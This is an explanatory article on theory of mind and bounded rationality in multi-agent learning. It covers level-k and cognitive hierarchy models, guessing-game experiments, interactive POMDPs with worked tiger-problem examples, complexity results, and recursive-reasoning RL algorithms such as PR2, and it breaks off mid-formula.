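# Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Learning and the Assumption of Bounded Rationality

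## Agents that reason about each other's reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and reasoning to others and to predict their behaviour from these. Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several agents learning in one environment. In this field, an agent's theory of mind is a model of how the other agents decide, which it uses before it acts. If the other agents also have such models, a complete model of them has to include their models of the agent itself. Researchers usually keep this nesting finite by assuming bounded rationality, meaning that the other agents decide with limited computation, memory or information.

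The idea comes from animal research by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to predict what others will do. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a person struggling to reach bananas and picked the photograph of the right solution in 21 of 24 trials, although they granted that familiarity with similar problems could also explain this first result. In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapt the psychological terms to artificial agents by treating a goal as a reward, an intention as a rule for acting, and a belief as the private information from which an agent infers what the others currently intend.

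### Games, best responses and moving targets

The usual formal setting is the stochastic game, a multi-agent decision problem in which joint actions, together with chance, determine each agent's reward and the next state. For example, two robots on a grid might have to move a heavy box. The state records the positions of the robots and the box. At each step, both robots simultaneously choose to move, lift or wait. The box moves only if both lift at once, so the value of lifting for one robot depends on what the other does.

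A policy is an agent's rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each action. Each agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount on later ones. Since that sum depends on everybody's policy, no policy is best in itself. A best response is the policy with the highest expected payoff given a prediction of what the others will do. If the others' policies hold still, an agent can find its best response by averaging over their actions, as if they were part of the environment's own randomness:

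T′(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here T is the probability that state s leads to state s′ when agent i plays aᵢ and the others play a₋ᵢ, and π₋ᵢ is the others' joint policy. The sum runs over all the others' possible joint actions, which leaves agent i with an ordinary single-agent problem.

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Other games have several equilibria. Suppose two players each have a left and a right button, and each earns 10 if they press the same one and nothing otherwise. Both pressing left is an equilibrium, and so is both pressing right. A third equilibrium is for each to decide by tossing a coin, which earns them only 5 each on average.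 A player who is sure that the other will play some equilibrium still has to guess which one.

Learning makes prediction harder because the other agents' policies change. In the formula above, T stays the same, but T′ contains π₋ᵢ, which changes whenever another agent learns. For any one robot, the same action in the same state has different odds this week than last, and researchers call such an environment non-stationary. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores higher in any single round whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an opponent who defects at random three times in four, a learner correctly settles on always defecting. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, which copies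 the learner's previous move, the same policy keeps both players defecting.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the algorithms for coping with such changes into five categories of increasing sophistication: ignore them, forget old observations, prepare for a particular type of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or use a theory of mind, which assumes that the opponent is also modelling the agent. Here "opponent" includes partners. A model learned only from past moves tends to lag behind an opponent that adapts, whereas an agent with a theory of mind may be able to predict the adaptation if it is right about how the opponent reasons.

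### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a simple game that illustrates nested predictions, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player does not reason about the others, and the modeller has to stipulate its guess, say 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to guess 50 and guesses two thirds of that, 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to be level-1 players and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. The guess at level k is 50·(2/3)ᵏ, which falls below 1 at level 10 and approaches 0 without reaching it.

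The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If the highest number anyone chose were 5, two thirds of the average would be at most about 3.3, so whoever chose 5 would have had a better chance with a lower number. The same argument rules out every number above 0. A player should therefore guess 0 if they are certain that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

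Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with real people. Groups of 15 to 18 sat too far apart to talk and played four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) a round. In the two-thirds version, which 67 people played, nobody guessed 0 in the first round. The average guess was 36.7, so the target was about 24.5, and it ranged from about 22 to 26.5 across the four sessions. A player who guessed the equilibrium of 0 would have missed by more than 20 points in every session. Players did best to reason about one step further than the others typically did. A level-2 guess of 22.2 would have missed the overall target by about 2, and a level-3 guess of 14.8 by almost 10.

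Almost half of the guesses were near the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. Nagel counted guesses in bands around each predicted number (20 to 25 for level 2, for instance), and the guesses fit those numbers only loosely. But they clustered in the bands more than chance would explain, both in this version and in versions where the target was one half or four thirds of the average.

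Nagel found that players did not reason more deeply as their guesses fell towards 0 over the later rounds. Measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice stayed around two steps throughout. A simpler rule explained the movement better: players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73 percent of the adjustments went in the direction this rule predicts. A group can thus move towards an equilibrium without any member carrying out the reasoning that defines it.

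### The regress and the reasons for cutting it

The steps of the guessing game also apply to agents in general. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, a 2026 paper on agents built from large language models, defines them recursively. A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. A ToM-1 agent assumes that its partner is ToM-0, predicts the partner's action and chooses the action that best fits that prediction. A ToM-k agent assumes that its partner is ToM-(k−1). The agent's depth, k, is the number of nested steps of reasoning about others that it performs. Depth is also called level, order or sophistication.

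The definition sets no limit on k. If agent A models B, and B models A, then A's prediction of B depends on B's prediction of A, which depends on A's prediction of B. The economist Colin Camerer described the pattern in a profile published by Caltech: "It can go on and on." An equilibrium resolves this circularity by requiring all the predictions to be correct at once. But that requirement is a condition on the finished set of policies, and does not give an agent a way to find them or to know which equilibrium to expect when there are several.

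One reason to stop early is the computation required, since each further level in Zhu and colleagues' scheme means solving another complete decision problem. The task is even harder for an agent that is unsure which level it faces. Its exact best response requires planning under uncertainty about something it cannot see, and over an unlimited horizon that problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Zhu and colleagues therefore use an approximation. People also have tight limits. Premack and Woodruff suggest that people become uncomfortable at about four embedded steps, of the kind in "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games* starts from the intuition that working memory constrains each additional step more tightly, and derives from it a particular distribution of reasoning depths across a population.

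The computation that deeper reasoning requires cannot fully explain why players stop early, though. In the guessing game, anyone with a calculator can multiply by two thirds ten times. A player who guesses 22.2 may be unable to reason further, or may reason all the way to 0 but doubt that the others do. Both kinds of player make the same guess, but only the first is limited in how deeply they can reason.

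Human play gives a second reason for cutting the regress. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) starts from the finding that players in many experiments are not in equilibrium. In its model, each player assumes his strategy is the most sophisticated in the game and best-responds to a mixture of players at all lower levels. Camerer says in the Caltech profile that people take only a few steps of reasoning, and usually just one. This evidence is good when the other agents are people playing an unfamiliar game, but much weaker for artificial agents, whose depth of reasoning depends on how they were built or trained.

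The third reason is logical. Any agent that builds its prediction up step by step needs a starting point for the recursion before it can produce an answer. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues count this among the limitations of the approach, since somebody has to specify the basic strategies in advance. The choice strongly affects how many steps of reasoning a guess seems to show. If level-0 players guessed 100 instead of 50, levels 1 to 3 would guess 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, and a guess of 30 would look like three steps of reasoning instead of a little more than one.

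Nagel could check the assumed starting point against data from the guessing game. When the target is four thirds of the average, a process that starts at 100 stays there and cannot explain why guesses clustered at lower numbers, whereas one that starts at 50 can. Few stochastic games have a starting point as obvious as 50. Zhu and colleagues suggest a level-0 agent that picks its actions at random or follows some simple rule, while the ToM-0 agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* picks the action it values most but ignores that its partner is an agent. Agents defined in these two ways can behave very differently, and the difference affects every level built on them.

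### Limited depth and noisy choice

Bounded rationality in this literature covers two separate limits. An agent of limited depth stops after a few steps of reasoning about others, but it may then choose perfectly given the prediction it has reached. An agent with noisy choice may predict the others well and still fail to pick the best action every time. The standard model of noisy choice is the softmax rule, which economists call quantal choice:

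P(a) ∝ exp(λ·U(a))

P(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a, and U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, given what the agent predicts about the others. The parameter λ is the choice precision. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as λ grows the agent approaches an exact best response.

Take two actions worth 2 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent picks the better one half the time, at λ = 1 about 73 percent of the time, and at λ = 3 about 95 percent. The rule also makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. With a third action worth 0 and λ = 1, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A value of λ means nothing apart from the units of payoff, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. (Many papers also use the letter λ for an unrelated quantity, the average depth in a population, for which the other common symbol is τ.)

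Limited depth and noisy choice can occur separately. In the basic level-k model, players reason to a limited depth but choose exact best responses to their beliefs. In quantal response equilibrium, a relative of Nash equilibrium, players have accurate beliefs about each other but choose by a noisy rule. Nagel's data suggest that a model of people needs something besides depth. In the two-thirds game the target can never exceed 66.7, so a higher guess is never better than 66.7, whatever a player believes about the others. Yet 10 percent of first-round guesses were above 67. Those players guessed without regard to the others, misunderstood the game, or made an error. The two limits also interact, because an agent that expects noisy opponents should respond to the whole spread of their likely actions, and its best response can then differ from its best response to their single most likely action.

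Researchers have dealt with the regress in four ways. The most common is to fix the agent's depth of reasoning in advance and have it assume that the others reason less deeply. Another is to have the agent estimate the others' depth from their behaviour and adjust its own to match. A third, more theoretical approach removes the limit on depth and looks for conditions under which agents can predict one another without a bottom level. The fourth predicts the others' behaviour directly from their past actions, without modelling their reasoning.

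## Planning with nested beliefs cut off at a fixed level

An agent that fixes its depth of reasoning in advance must also choose how to model the agents at each level. The most ambitious choice is to treat them as planners with goals, beliefs and private observations. The agent can then use their goals and beliefs to predict what they will do in situations where nobody has seen them act, which it could not do by extrapolating from past moves. If a robot knows that its partner wants to move a box but has not found it, the robot can expect the partner to search, even if the partner has never searched before.

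Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee developed an early version of this idea, the recursive modelling method, in the 1990s. The agent writes down a table of its own payoffs for every combination of actions. To predict the other agent, it writes down the table it thinks the other is using, then the table it thinks the other attributes to it, and so on. Where its knowledge runs out, it assumes all actions are equally likely. It then works back up to its own table, finding the best response at each one. Each table describes a single joint choice, so the basic method leaves out what the agents learn between one choice and the next.

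Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the approach to agents that act repeatedly and cannot see everything. Their framework, the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), builds on the POMDP, a standard model for a single agent.

### From one agent to two

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the state directly. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After every action, it receives an observation, updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

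In the best-known example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears a growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. An agent that starts out thinking the two doors equally likely and hears one growl from the left is 85 percent sure that the tiger is there. Its expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 0.85·10 − 0.15·100 = −6.5, so it does better to listen again. A second growl from the left makes it about 97 percent sure, and the expected reward for opening that door rises to about 6.7.

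In an I-POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about the other agents. For an agent i facing one other agent j, the set of interactive states is

IS(i, ℓ) = S × M(j, ℓ−1)

Each interactive state combines a physical state from S with a model of agent j from M. Agent i's belief is a probability distribution over interactive states, so i can believe that the tiger is probably on the left and that j probably thinks it is on the right.

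An intentional model of j consists of j's belief, its possible actions and observations, its idea of how the world changes and how reliable its observations are, its rewards, and the criterion by which it chooses, such as maximising discounted reward. Everything except the belief is called j's frame. Agent i can solve such a model like any other planning problem and predict that j will follow the solution. In the model, j's idea of the world may be wrong. A subintentional model predicts j's actions without assuming that j has beliefs or preferences. One example is a finite-state controller, which moves between preset actions depending on what it observes. Another is fictitious play, in which i assumes that j draws its actions from a fixed distribution and estimates that distribution from past frequencies. Agent i can assign some probability to both kinds of model at once.

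The nesting stops at the strategy level, ℓ. A level-0 belief covers only the physical state. A level-1 belief covers the physical state and level-0 models of j, a level-2 belief covers level-1 models, and so on. Infinitely nested beliefs raise mathematical problems.

A level-0 agent in an I-POMDP is more capable than one in the guessing game. It treats the others' actions as noise in the environment, but it still plans as well as it can given that noise. In that respect it is closer to the player who guesses 33.3 than to the one who guesses 50. The modeller now has to choose the noise arbitrarily, and usually assumes that the others pick each action equally often.

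### Updating a belief about a belief

In the two-agent tiger problem, both agents face the same two doors. Besides growls, each agent may hear a creak from the left or right door, which suggests that the other agent has opened it. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door.

Agent i needs to predict j even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the tiger's location. If i has heard two growls from the left, it expects to gain about 6.7 by opening the right door. But if j has just opened a door, those growls are out of date, the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either door, and opening either one has an expected payoff of −45.

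Agent i's new probability for a physical state s′ and a model θ′ of j is

b′(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ b(s, θ) · Pr(aⱼ | θ) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · τ

The sum runs over the old states s, the old models θ, j's possible actions aⱼ and j's possible observations oⱼ. T gives the probability of the new state, and Oᵢ and Oⱼ give the probabilities of each agent's observations. The last factor, τ, is 1 if an agent with model θ would have model θ′ after taking action aⱼ and observing oⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

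As a numerical example, suppose agent i is undecided about where the tiger is and is sure that j is an equally undecided level-0 agent. Agent i listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

First, i predicts j's action from its model of j. An undecided agent loses 1 by listening and 45 on average by opening a door, so i expects j to listen. Since neither agent opens a door, the tiger stays where it is.

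Next, i considers both growls that j could have heard, since it cannot observe which one j did hear, and updates its model of j's belief for each. In this model, j's probability that the tiger is on the left becomes 85 percent if j heard a growl from the left and 15 percent if j heard one from the right. Finally, i weights all the combinations by how well they fit the growl that it heard itself.

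| Tiger | j's belief that it is on the left | Probability before i uses its own growl | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 42.5% | 72.25% |
| Left | 15% | 7.5% | 12.75% |
| Right | 85% | 7.5% | 2.25% |
| Right | 15% | 42.5% | 12.75% |

Agent i is now 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5 percent sure that j also thinks the left is more likely. After a single step, i has gone from considering one possible state of mind for j to considering two.

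The last step can also distinguish between models that predict different actions. Suppose that, some rounds later, i gives equal weight to a model in which j opens the right door and one in which j listens. Suppose also that i hears j's action correctly 90 percent of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two sounds. A creak from the right then raises the first model's probability from 50 to about 95 percent, and silence lowers it to about 5 percent. The same calculation can help i learn about j's goals, or detect that j is trying to deceive it, if i's candidate models include a j with those goals or that intent.

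If i reasons at level 2, it models j as a level-1 agent. To update j's belief, i has to repeat the procedure from j's point of view, with j predicting i's actions and considering what i might have observed. The recursion stops at level 0, where an ordinary POMDP update is enough.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that modelling the other agent as rational gives a higher value function than treating it as noise. A value function is the reward an agent expects given its beliefs, so the agent gains this advantage in actual play only to the extent that its beliefs about the other agent are accurate.

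### The cost of another level

Before agent i can use an intentional model to predict another agent, it has to solve that agent's planning problem. If i considers M models at each level and there are ℓ levels, it has to solve about M^ℓ POMDPs. With 10 models at each level, that is about 1,000 POMDPs for 3 levels and 10,000 for 4.

Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. M is also a compromise, since j's belief can be any probability between 0 and 1 and i can consider only some of them.

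*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) describes three difficulties. The "curse of dimensionality" is that agent i's belief ranges jointly over physical states and all of agent j's possible beliefs. The "curse of history" is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead i looks. The "curse of nested reasoning" is that each further level of nesting makes the first two worse.

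Most practical methods approximate the belief by sampling. *A Particle Filtering Based Approach to Approximating Interactive POMDPs* presents the interactive particle filter, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) developed further in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*. The filter replaces the full distribution with a limited number of guesses, called particles. One particle might be that the tiger is on the left and j is 85 percent sure of it. The algorithm samples an action for j from each particle's model, samples the next physical state, and updates j's belief. It then weights the particles by how well they fit i's actual observation, copies those with high weights, and drops those with low weights. At level 2, the j in each particle has its own set of particles, and the algorithm calls itself one level down. With two levels and 100 particles in each set,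 there are 10,000 particles at the bottom level.

The filter helps with dimensionality but, as Hoang and Low point out, not with the curse of history. A rival method, interactive point-based value iteration, eases the curse of history but not that of dimensionality. It plans for a selected set of beliefs instead of all possible ones, but the number of beliefs that j could reach grows exponentially with the horizon. In Hoang and Low's small test problems, it could not plan more than a few steps ahead. It also needs j's true initial belief to be among the candidates, which i often cannot ensure. Bayes' rule cannot add a missing model, because it only shifts probability among the models i already considers.

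Other methods reduce the number of models. If j would listen whether it is 50 or 60 percent sure, i gains little by distinguishing the two beliefs. Doshi and colleagues therefore group models that are likely to behave alike and keep a few representatives of each group. Policy iteration instead represents each agent's plan as a finite-state controller and repeatedly searches for changes that raise the controller's expected reward. Agent i predicts j's behavior with a nested controller of the same kind. This saves work because a few nodes represent many beliefs.

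Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2019), in *IPOMDP-Net*, built the I-POMDP calculation into a neural network. The network outperformed one with no model of the other agent, and generalised better to larger environments it had not seen in training.

### Learning what the other agent wants

The original particle filter assumes that i knows j's frame, including j's rewards, and is unsure only about j's beliefs. Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, dropped most of that assumption. In their version of the tiger problem, i knows which actions and observations are possible for j and that j maximises discounted reward, but has to learn eight numbers that describe j's initial belief, how j thinks the tiger moves, how well j hears, and j's three rewards. The nesting is fixed at level 1, so i does not have to learn how deeply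 j reasons.

In the hardest of three tests, j waited for three growls in a row from the same side and then opened the opposite door. It was this cautious partly because, as a level-0 agent, it expected i to choose at random between listening and opening either door, and so to reset the tiger's position at random two times in three. The tiger never moves by itself, but on that assumption it stays on the same side from one step to the next with a probability of only 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2, or about 0.67.

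Agent i started with no knowledge of the eight numbers and allowed any reward between −200 and 200. After 50 steps with 2,000 particles, its average estimates were close to the true values. It estimated j's hearing accuracy at 0.82 (true value 0.85) and j's rewards at −0.95, −99.23 and 10.09 (true values −1, −100 and 10).

The reward estimates are suspiciously accurate. An agent with half of j's rewards (−0.5, −50 and 5) would behave exactly like j, because halving every reward does not change which plan is best. Agent i never sees j's rewards, only indirect signs of what j does, so j's behaviour cannot explain why the estimates settled near −100 and not near −50. Han and Gmytrasiewicz note a related problem with their two easier opponents. One of them always listened, and many combinations of beliefs and rewards lead to that policy.

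The prediction results are more convincing, and they do not depend on getting the scale of the rewards right. On average over ten runs against each opponent, i made the fewest prediction errors with intentional models, more with fictitious play, and the most when it assumed that j acted at random.

Another version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NIPS, with models up to level 3 and a second test problem involving drones. The conference's published reviews (2018) were mixed. One reviewer could conclude only that intentional models of any level did better than the subintentional one. Another objected that the method needed 1,000 or 2,000 samples for very small problems and took a long time to run with just two levels of nesting, and asked why anyone would not use a subintentional model for larger problems.

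### Whether depth is what makes the problem hard

In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) found no mathematical support for the idea that deep reasoning makes theory of mind computationally intractable and that limiting depth solves the problem. The idea seems natural if every level multiplies the work.

Dynamic epistemic logic describes a situation as a set of possible worlds. For each agent, it specifies which worlds the agent considers possible, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them. It describes an event similarly, as a set of things that might have happened, some of which an agent may be unable to tell apart. To update the situation, one combines each world with each of those things that could have happened in it. Van de Pol and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether a given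 statement, such as "Ayla thinks that Murat believes in unicorns", is true after a series of events. The order of a statement is the number of beliefs nested in it, which is two here.

They proved that the general task is PSPACE-complete. Limiting the order does not make it tractable. Even with one agent and first-order statements, the task is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. Limiting both the number of updates, u, and the number of alternatives in each, e, does make it tractable. The final situation can have up to e^u times as many worlds as the first. Ten updates can multiply the number of worlds by 1,024 with two alternatives each, and by 59,049 with three.

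*Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) gives an example in which deeply nested knowledge needs only a small description. Two generals want to attack at the same time, but can communicate only through a messenger who may be captured. After the first message arrives, the second general knows the plan. After a reply arrives, the first general knows that the second knows, and each further message adds a level. The description of the situation grows by only one world per message, so after 100 messages the generals' knowledge is nested 100 levels deep and the description contains 102 worlds.

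van de Pol and colleagues are careful about how far their result goes. Higher-order reasoning may still be difficult for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory. They also left open whether limiting the order might help in combination with at least three or four other limits. Bolander and Lequen later settled the 14 combinations of limits that were still undecided, and found 12 of them intractable and 2 tractable.

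This result is consistent with the M^ℓ figure because the two measure different things. The result for the logic concerns the time needed to check one statement, relative to the size of a description that already contains everybody's nested beliefs, and no agent has to choose an action. The M^ℓ figure for an I-POMDP counts the planning problems that i must solve to predict the others' actions. That number grows exponentially with depth only if i considers more than one model at each level. With M = 1, there is one problem at any depth. In both formalisms, the main source of difficulty is the number of possibilities to keep track of. In an I-POMDP, depth multiplies that number, so limiting depth greatly reduces the work, but the POMDP at the bottom remains hard.

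Hoang and Low reduce the computation needed for deeper nesting by limiting what agents can be uncertain about. In their nested MDP, both agents can see the whole state, so neither has to model the other's beliefs about it. Each agent best-responds to a mixture of the levels below it, as in a cognitive hierarchy, and needs only one policy per level, which all higher levels can reuse. The computing time is proportional to k·h·|S|², where k is the depth, h is the number of steps planned ahead and |S| is the number of states, so going from three levels to six doubles the computing time.

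For problems with hidden information, Hoang and Low propose a compromise called I-POMDP Lite. Agent i keeps an ordinary belief about the physical state but predicts j's actions as if j could see that state fully. They prove that, for a level-0 agent, this assumption changes the estimated value of each action only slightly if observations and the effects of actions are nearly certain. They also report better and more robust performance than earlier I-POMDP approximations, with much less planning time.

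The compromise would fail in the tiger problem. A j that could see through the doors would never listen, and would open the right-hand door whenever the tiger was on the left. The real j spends most of its time listening, and sometimes opens the wrong door because a growl misled it. Agent i can predict such mistakes only if it models what j believes.

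## Learning policies for agents assumed to reason a few steps

An I-POMDP agent needs to know in advance how its environment works. A learning agent usually starts without that knowledge, tries actions, and adjusts its policy based on its rewards. Researchers can give such an agent a simple theory of mind by building a short hierarchy of reasoning into the learning algorithm. Before the agent acts, it simulates one, two or three steps of reasoning about the other agents and responds to the result.

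Each further step of reasoning takes little extra compute, because it requires one more pass through a neural network instead of a new set of planning problems. Assuming that opponents reason a few steps may also be accurate for the opponents that the agent will meet. Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) argue in *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* against designing agents that can only handle opponents who play optimally. A self-driving car, for instance, shares the road with people, whose reasoning about each other is usually shallow.

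### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

In the level-k model, with π₀ as the stipulated level-0 policy, the policy at each higher level is

πₖ = the policy π that maximises J(π, πₖ₋₁)

J is the expected discounted reward from playing π when the others play πₖ₋₁. To set the mixture of lower levels in the cognitive hierarchy, Camerer and colleagues assume that the levels in a population follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so that the share of players at level k is

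f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

A level-k player knows the relative shares of all the lower levels but gives no weight to its own level or to higher ones. Its belief that another player is at level h is therefore

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)) for h < k, and 0 otherwise.

Take τ = 1.5 in a large group playing the two-thirds game. Level 1 is 1.5 times as common as level 0, so a level-2 player puts weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on levels 0 and 1. It expects an average of 0.4·50 + 0.6·33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model. The two models diverge further at higher levels:

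| Level | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The cognitive-hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3. If the players' levels actually follow this distribution, the target is also about 22.3, so the deepest reasoners are almost exactly right. If the same population guessed as the level-k model predicts, the target would be about 20.2 and a level-4 player would miss it by 10. Deeper players in that model have less accurate beliefs because they ignore everyone except the players one level below them.

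*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) connects the two models with a parameter p, which controls how strongly players overweight others close to their own level. A level-k player's weight on level h is proportional to p^(k−h)·f(h). At p = 1 this is the cognitive hierarchy model, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the level-k model. With Poisson levels, lowering p from 1 has the same effect on beliefs as raising τ to τ/p. At p = 0.5, the level-2 player above would put weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on levels 0 and 1 and guess 25.

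The mixture also gives more sensible predictions in some other games. Suppose many firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for 30 percent of them. Level-0 firms enter half the time, so a level-1 firm expects overcrowding and stays out. In the level-k model, a level-2 firm then expects an empty market and enters, a level-3 firm expects a full one and stays out, and so on. Averaged over levels, predicted entry jumps only once, when there is room for half the firms, whereas entry in experiments rises steadily with the room available. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-2 firm expects 20 percent of the others to enter, so it enters if there is room for 30 percent but not if there is room for only 10 percent.

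### The human estimate

People's mean level of reasoning is about 1.5. Camerer and colleagues estimated this mean, τ, separately for 60 games and found a median of 1.55, with half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. In 24 data sets from guessing games, the estimates of τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Letting the share of people at each level vary freely, instead of following a Poisson distribution, improved the fit by less than 1 percent in four of the five data sets they checked.

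The estimated number of reasoning steps depends on who is playing and for how much. In a three-player guessing game, it was 0.1 for students at a city college, 1.8 for students at nearby Caltech, and 3.7 for a group of game theorists. In another version, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled it. Even one person's level may not carry over between games. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber) found that people's levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games but had virtually no correlation within another.

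It is also unclear how many people reason this way. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Inferring Player Strategy Types* (Hahn, Goswami and Mela, 2015) estimated that only about 25 percent of the players in its guessing game could have been using this kind of step-by-step reasoning. The evidence is better that people expect a mixture of levels. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) asked people to predict how others had played, and many expected a few naive players alongside others who best-respond to those naive players.

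### Predicting the reply to one's own action

Learning agents have a further reason to reason about each other, which a small game illustrates. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row plays 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both play 1, the row player prefers to switch to 2. The column player then prefers 2 as well, which makes the row player prefer 1, and then the column player prefers 1 again. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each action half the time. If each player gradually shifts towards whichever action has the higher expected reward against the other's current policy, their probabilities circle this equilibrium and never reach it.

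Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to how learning algorithms usually represent the agents' joint policy. Most treat the agents' actions as independent, so the joint policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s). Their method, PR2, writes it as

π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | s) = πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ)

The last factor is the conditional policy, which describes the others' reply to agent i's action. Agent i considers an action, predicts the reply, and values the action by the reward it then expects. Since the agents move at the same time, none can reply within a single step, so the conditional policy is better understood as a guess at how the others would adapt if agent i kept choosing that action.

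Agent i does not know the true conditional policy, so it learns an approximation, ρ:

ρ(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) ∝ exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Qᵢ is the long-run reward agent i expects from a combination of actions. The formula resembles the softmax rule for noisy choice, but it uses agent i's own rewards instead of the opponent's. Agent i therefore predicts the others will tend to do what is best for agent i.

That is reasonable if everyone shares the same goal. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each earn 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if neither does. If only one hunts it, that hunter earns 1 and the other earns 3. A hunter who expects the other to choose at random earns 2.5 on average from either choice. With PR2's formula, the hunter predicts a 95 percent chance that the other will join if it hunts the stag, which makes the stag worth about 3.9. Not hunting it is worth about 2.7, so the hunter chooses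 the stag.

In the row-and-column game, the same formula can be badly wrong. If the row player plays 1, it earns 3 when the column player chooses 2 and nothing otherwise, so the formula gives a 95 percent probability that the column player will choose 2. But the column player earns more by choosing 1.

PR2 nevertheless reached the equilibrium of this game when it played against itself. Wen and colleagues prove that PR2 converges in self-play in symmetric games with a single equilibrium, if that equilibrium is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point. In another test, two agents shared a reward with a low peak of 0 and a high peak of 10, separated by a deep valley. The agents started on the side of the low peak. Pairs of PR2 agents found the high peak, while almost all the other algorithms stopped at the low one. When PR2's partner used a different algorithm, the pair settled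 on the low peak if that algorithm modelled other agents and reached neither peak if it didn't.

The other tests took place in Particle World, a set of simulated tasks in which agents move among landmarks. PR2 did best when three agents had to work together to cover three landmarks. In competitive tasks it beat most of its rivals but lost to MADDPG, most heavily in a task that rewarded deception. MADDPG trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward they will bring. Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to MADDPG's critic, which had access to PR2's policies during training. PR2's assumption that opponents will be helpful may also have contributed.

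### Rolling the reasoning out to a chosen level

PR2 performs one step of this reasoning. Generalized recursive reasoning (GR2), by three of the same researchers, extends it to any level. If b stands for the opponent's action, a level-k agent chooses according to

πₖ(aₖ | s) ∝ ∫∫ πₖ(aₖ | s, bₖ₋₁) · ρₖ₋₁(bₖ₋₁ | s, aₖ₋₂) · πₖ₋₂(aₖ₋₂ | s) daₖ₋₂ dbₖ₋₁

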